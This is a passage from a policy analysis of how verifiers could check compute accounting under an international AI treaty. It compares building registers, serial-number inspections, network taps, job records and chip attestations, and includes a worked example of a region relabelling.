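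The provider could also send the verifier a daily cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the whole table. The code doesn't reveal the table, but if anyone later changed an old line, the table would no longer produce the same code. Harack and colleagues propose commitments for records of computing work, and the method would suit a list of buildings equally well.

A commitment can't show that the table was true in the first place. Providers can also make honest mistakes, as Google did in Paris. Inspectors would have to visit buildings and compare them with the table. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspection, in which inspectors compare a facility's plans with the building, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms.

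This check needs no new technology. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose giving governments 120 days to submit their first register of clusters, and adding a region column would be a small part of that work. The register would show a relabelling directly, and a hardware move as a change in the number of chips, if the provider declared them. It would not cover jobs or customers.

### Counting chips by serial number

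Inspectors can check the numbers in the table by visiting the buildings with a list of the serial numbers of the chips in each one. They would need to pick serial numbers from the list and ask to see those chips, which would reveal missing ones, and also look up the chips in randomly chosen racks, which would reveal undeclared ones.

They don't have to look at every chip. If a fraction $f$ of the listed chips is missing and inspectors pick $n$ serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about

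$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

Suppose a building should have 20,000 chips but 200 (1 percent) are missing. Inspectors who check a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 40 are missing, they would need a sample of about 1,500 for the same chance.

A missing chip may have failed. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify that its owner has destroyed it. Under this rule, Google would have needed certificates for any AI chips in the cluster it retired after the Paris fire.

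To count chips, inspectors need access to every building, and the chips need serial numbers that are hard to copy. Inspectors also have to visit all of a provider's buildings at the same time, or use cameras and seals to cover the gap between visits, as nuclear inspectors do. Counting by building works even where zones share a building, as in Stockholm, because inspectors don't need to know which zone a chip belongs to.

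On-site verification is the most ready to use of the five checks, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it "currently deployable". The same paper cites Brundage and colleagues, who found that it isn't yet feasible to do the most demanding kind of audit, which involves short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites as a precedent an arms-control treaty that allowed a limited number of highly structured inspections to count specific hardware.

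The workload also looks manageable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that inspecting advanced AI chips would cost about as much as the IAEA's inspections, or less. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. That number is within the range of the 2023 estimate of data centers above 10 megawatts. An agreement that covered much smaller sites would include more of them, and the number would no longer be comparable.

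### Watching the links between regions

Counting the chips in a region can't show whether a job moves to another region or runs across several. To detect this, a verifier could attach a network tap, a device that copies traffic, to each cable that leaves the region. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the traffic into and out of an AI cluster. The recordings are raw evidence that a verifier would need other checks to interpret, and the method isn't meant to find undeclared chips.

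The tap can produce a commitment for each block of traffic while the provider keeps the data, so the verifier doesn't have to receive any customer's data. If the verifier later asks about a block, the provider reveals it inside a secure data center that both sides oversee. A program there confirms that the block matches the commitment and tests it against the rules.

Storing all the traffic between regions would be a problem. A provider that moves 200 petabytes a day, as Meta's data-copying program might, would accumulate 18 exabytes in 90 days. It could instead keep a random sample of one block in a thousand, or 18 petabytes. If a 10-terabyte checkpoint were split into 1-gigabyte blocks, about ten of its 10,000 blocks would be in the sample. The verifier would have to recognize them as parts of a checkpoint, which would be hard if the provider hadn't declared the move.

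A tap also has to be at the region's boundary, which can move. If a provider reassigns a building to a neighboring region, its cables to buildings in the old region become links between regions, and they may have no taps. Taps at the edge of each building would avoid this.

Harack and colleagues think engineers could build some monitoring devices of this kind within several months of focused effort, but they see many open questions about the cost and difficulty of recording traffic at scale. They also warn that seeing all the data entering or leaving a data center doesn't reveal its full meaning. Baker and colleagues consider taps between individual chips more informative, but those would require new hardware next to the chips.

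A treaty could also limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside, which would be enough for answering users' requests but not for exchanging gradients. They expect this to be feasible with minor changes to existing technology. However, training methods that rarely synchronize need much less bandwidth, so the limit would now have to be stricter.

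An outside verifier would see a job that spans regions, or a workload moving between them, only if its traffic stood out, which depends on how engineers designed the job. Remote use of a region's compute would also produce traffic, but that traffic would not identify the customer.

### Testing job records by re-running samples

A provider's scheduler records most of what a verifier needs to trace a job, but the provider writes the entries. The verifier can test them by repeating some of the work. The provider declares a training run with its code, its data and the checkpoints it saved along the way. The verifier picks a segment at random, loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment onto chips that both sides trust, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because AI chips don't always produce the same numbers.

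Suppose a run used 20,000 chips for 30 days and saved a checkpoint every hour, which gives 720 segments. If 5 percent of the segments are false, re-running 60 of them would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. But each segment takes 20,000 chip-hours, so a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need 50 days to check this one run. To finish sooner, a verifier would need to use shorter segments or a larger cluster, or accept less certainty.

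Re-running a segment can't show where the original work happened, because the same code and data produce nearly the same result in Finland as in Belgium. To account for compute by region, the verifier would still depend on the location the scheduler recorded, unless each job record also listed its chips' serial numbers and inspectors knew which building those chips were in.

A verifier also needs to know that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that measure the chips' power use, so that a verifier can compare it with what the declared work should need. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tests a version of this idea by measuring the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200. Its laboratory setup is very different from a data center with tens of thousands of chips.

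Customers provide a more independent record of location. A verifier could ask a random sample of them which region they rented in, how many chips they used and when, then compare their answers with the scheduler's entries. Customers could also reveal a relabelling, because machines they had rented in one region would start to appear on bills for another. This method wouldn't cover a building that a provider uses only for its own work.

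If both sides have to report, discrepancies between their reports also help assign blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a customer breaks a rule on a provider's chips, the provider's failure to report it could be a sign of complicity. For remote use, customer records are the only one of these checks that would normally identify the user. They are only as reliable as the provider's knowledge of who is behind each account, and the American rule on remote access has the same weakness.

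Providers and customers already keep most of these records. Re-running isn't ready because nobody has built the trusted clusters it requires. Baker and colleagues also note that researchers still need better tests for records forged to pass a re-run.

### Signed statements from the chips

Some AI chips can also produce records themselves. A security feature called secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software. That software can use a secret key in the chip to sign a certificate stating, for example, that a particular program trained a particular model on certain data. Baker and colleagues propose using such certificates to verify the declared work and to check that no other large jobs ran. If the certificates included a job number, a verifier could follow the job from region to region without relying on the scheduler's log.

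A certificate identifies a chip but not the region the provider has assigned it to. Harack and colleagues point out that a chip can prove which software it runs even if the verifier doesn't know where the chip is. A verifier can combine the chip's signature with a measurement of network delay to work out which country it is in, but if the provider assigned the chip to another region without moving it, nothing the chip could sign would change.

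A verifier could detect some hardware moves by requiring each chip to send a signed reply to a message every few seconds. If 2,000 chips were trucked from Ohio to Iowa, they would stop replying for many hours. One chip that stops replying is weak evidence of a move because AI chips often fail or need maintenance, but 2,000 chips in the same building stopping at once would be a good reason to call the operator, and perhaps to send an inspector.

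Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, which combines signed statements with protection for the data on the chip. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code on private data from more than one organization without revealing the data to one another. He thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models but would be unwise to rely on against a determined United States or China.

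Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect that chips able to withstand covert tampering by a state are two to five years away. If the flaws are in the hardware, owners might have to replace it, and Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. In 2026, signed statements can therefore support an agreement between allies or a contract between companies, but rival states would also need other evidence.

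### What each check would show

The table compares the five checks with the five ways across a region's boundary.

| Crossing | Table of buildings | On-site counts | Taps on links | Job and customer records | Signed statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware move | If declared | Yes | No | No | Partly: silence on the way, or a new country |
| Relabelling | If declared | Only as a false shortage | No | Only if customers rent there | No |
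| Workload move | No | No | Partly: a burst of traffic | If job numbers match across regions | If they identify the job |
| Spanning job | No | No | Partly: depends on the job's design | If job numbers match across regions | If they identify the job |
| Remote use | No | No | Partly: traffic without a name | If customers' identities are true | No |
| Ready in 2026? | Yes | Yes | No | Records yes, re-runs no | For commercial use |

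The two checks that are ready cover hardware moves and relabelling. Checking the other three crossings depends on the provider's records or on unfinished technology, and using a different unit of account wouldn't change that.

### One region over one month

A worked example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose a region called North has three zones, five buildings and 100,000 AI chips. Buildings A and B form zone 1, C and D form zone 2, and E is zone 3. The same provider has a neighboring region called South. Three things happen in a 30-day month:

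- After day 10, the provider reassigns building D, with its 12,000 chips, to South.
- After day 15, a training job that uses 10,000 chips in building C stops and continues on 10,000 chips in South.
- After day 20, a foreign customer starts renting 5,000 chips in building A.

No chip moves all month. Inspectors count the chips at the end and compare them with the books.

| Unit | Opening stock | Receipts | Shipments | Closing count | Unaccounted for |
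|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, relabelling declared | 100,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 88,000 | 0 |
| North, relabelling not declared | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 88,000 | 12,000 |
| Building A | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Building B | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Building C | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Building D | 12,000 | 0 | 0 | 12,000 | 0 |
| Building E | 18,000 | 0 | 0 | 18,000 | 0 |

The regional balance is misleading whether or not the provider declares the change. It either shows a shipment that never took place or reports 12,000 chips as missing when they are still in their racks. The balance for each building is correct, and the relabelling appears only as a new region name next to building D in the provider's table.

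If a truck had taken 500 chips from building A out of the region without a record, the building and regional balances would both have been 500 short. The building's balance would also have shown inspectors where to start looking. If the truck had taken the chips to building E, in the same region, the regional balance would have shown no shortfall.

The relabelling also affects chip-hours. If North stops counting building D on day 10 and South doesn't start until its next monthly declaration, neither account would include the building's 5.76 million chip-hours from the last 20 days of the month. The forbidden training run in the earlier example would need only 5 million. An account for building D would have no such gap. Any job running in the building on day 10 would also appear to have moved from North to South, although it stayed on the same chips.

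Neither way of counting chips shows that the training job moved from building C to South. The job used 3.6 million chip-hours in each place, or 7.2 million in total. If the agreement limits a run to 5 million, each region's register shows a permitted job even though the whole run exceeded the limit. Registers for each building would have the same problem. A verifier would find the violation only by matching the two halves, either through a shared job number or by comparing the checkpoint that left C with the one that arrived in South.

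The foreign customer doesn't appear in any count of chips either. The customer could use up to 1.2 million chip-hours in ten days, and only the provider's customer records and the customer's own records would show who used them.

| Event | Chips by region | Chips by building | Register of jobs and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building D relabelled | False shipment or false shortage | No effect; new region in the table | Jobs in D appear to move |
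| Job moves to South | Not visible | Not visible | Visible if the two halves share a number |
| Foreign customer arrives | Not visible | Not visible | Visible if the identity is true |

The building is therefore the better unit for chips, and for jobs and customers neither unit is enough.

### Reporting by region and verifying by building

Regions could still be used in a compromise. A state would report to the other parties how many chips it has in each region. The verifier would also receive a confidential table of the buildings behind each total, with serial numbers, and send inspectors to a random selection of them. The building counts would have to add up to the regional total. If the provider relabelled a building as part of another region, the building's account would stay the same, and the regional totals would change on the date in the log.

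If inspectors visited two of North's five buildings every quarter, each building would have a 40 percent chance of a visit each time. A building with a false entry that stayed in the table all year would have an 87 percent chance of being visited at least once. The verifier could raise this chance by visiting more buildings, or by going first to those where the satellite images or electricity use didn't fit the declaration.

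Regions are useful even to a verifier that has a list of buildings, because customers' records use region names. An invoice for 500 chips in Frankfurt can't be compared with a list of addresses unless the list shows which addresses are in the Frankfurt region. Other states may also accept a regional total when the owner won't let them see more. A company that runs one big data center for itself may have no regions, and its government could report the building instead.

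Governments may object to sharing data center addresses, especially since Iran has attacked AWS data centers. Baker and colleagues respond that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear bases despite a similar risk. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 START I treaty came with a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams. This is a fair precedent for a secret list, although a state that isn't confident it can deter an attack has more to lose by sharing one. The largest data centers are also visible from space, so secrecy mainly protects the smaller ones.

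Cloud companies would probably object to notifying a verifier whenever they reorganized a region. Under the compromise, they could reorganize without asking permission and would only have to record the change, because the verifier keeps its accounts by building. The draft treaty's 14 days' notice for physical moves would be a bigger burden, especially if it applied to replacing single faulty chips, and an agreement might reasonably exempt small numbers of chips.

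A harder objection is that small gaps can add up. A forbidden run of 5 million chip-hours would use only 0.7 percent of the 720 million that a provider with a million chips has each month. To rule it out, a verifier would have to account for 99.3 percent of the chip-hours, however the provider divided them among regions or buildings. Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chips to work best where an agreement can tolerate significant errors. They suggest a lower limit for each part of an agreement, for example half the overall limit, so that two small violations don't add up to a large one. With dozens of regions, the limit for each would have to be far below half.

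A limit on training runs therefore needs a register of large jobs that covers a company's chips in every region and lists all the buildings each job used. Inspectors could check the listed buildings against their own counts, but they would need re-runs, power measurements or signed statements to find a job the company had left out, and those methods aren't yet ready for use between rivals.
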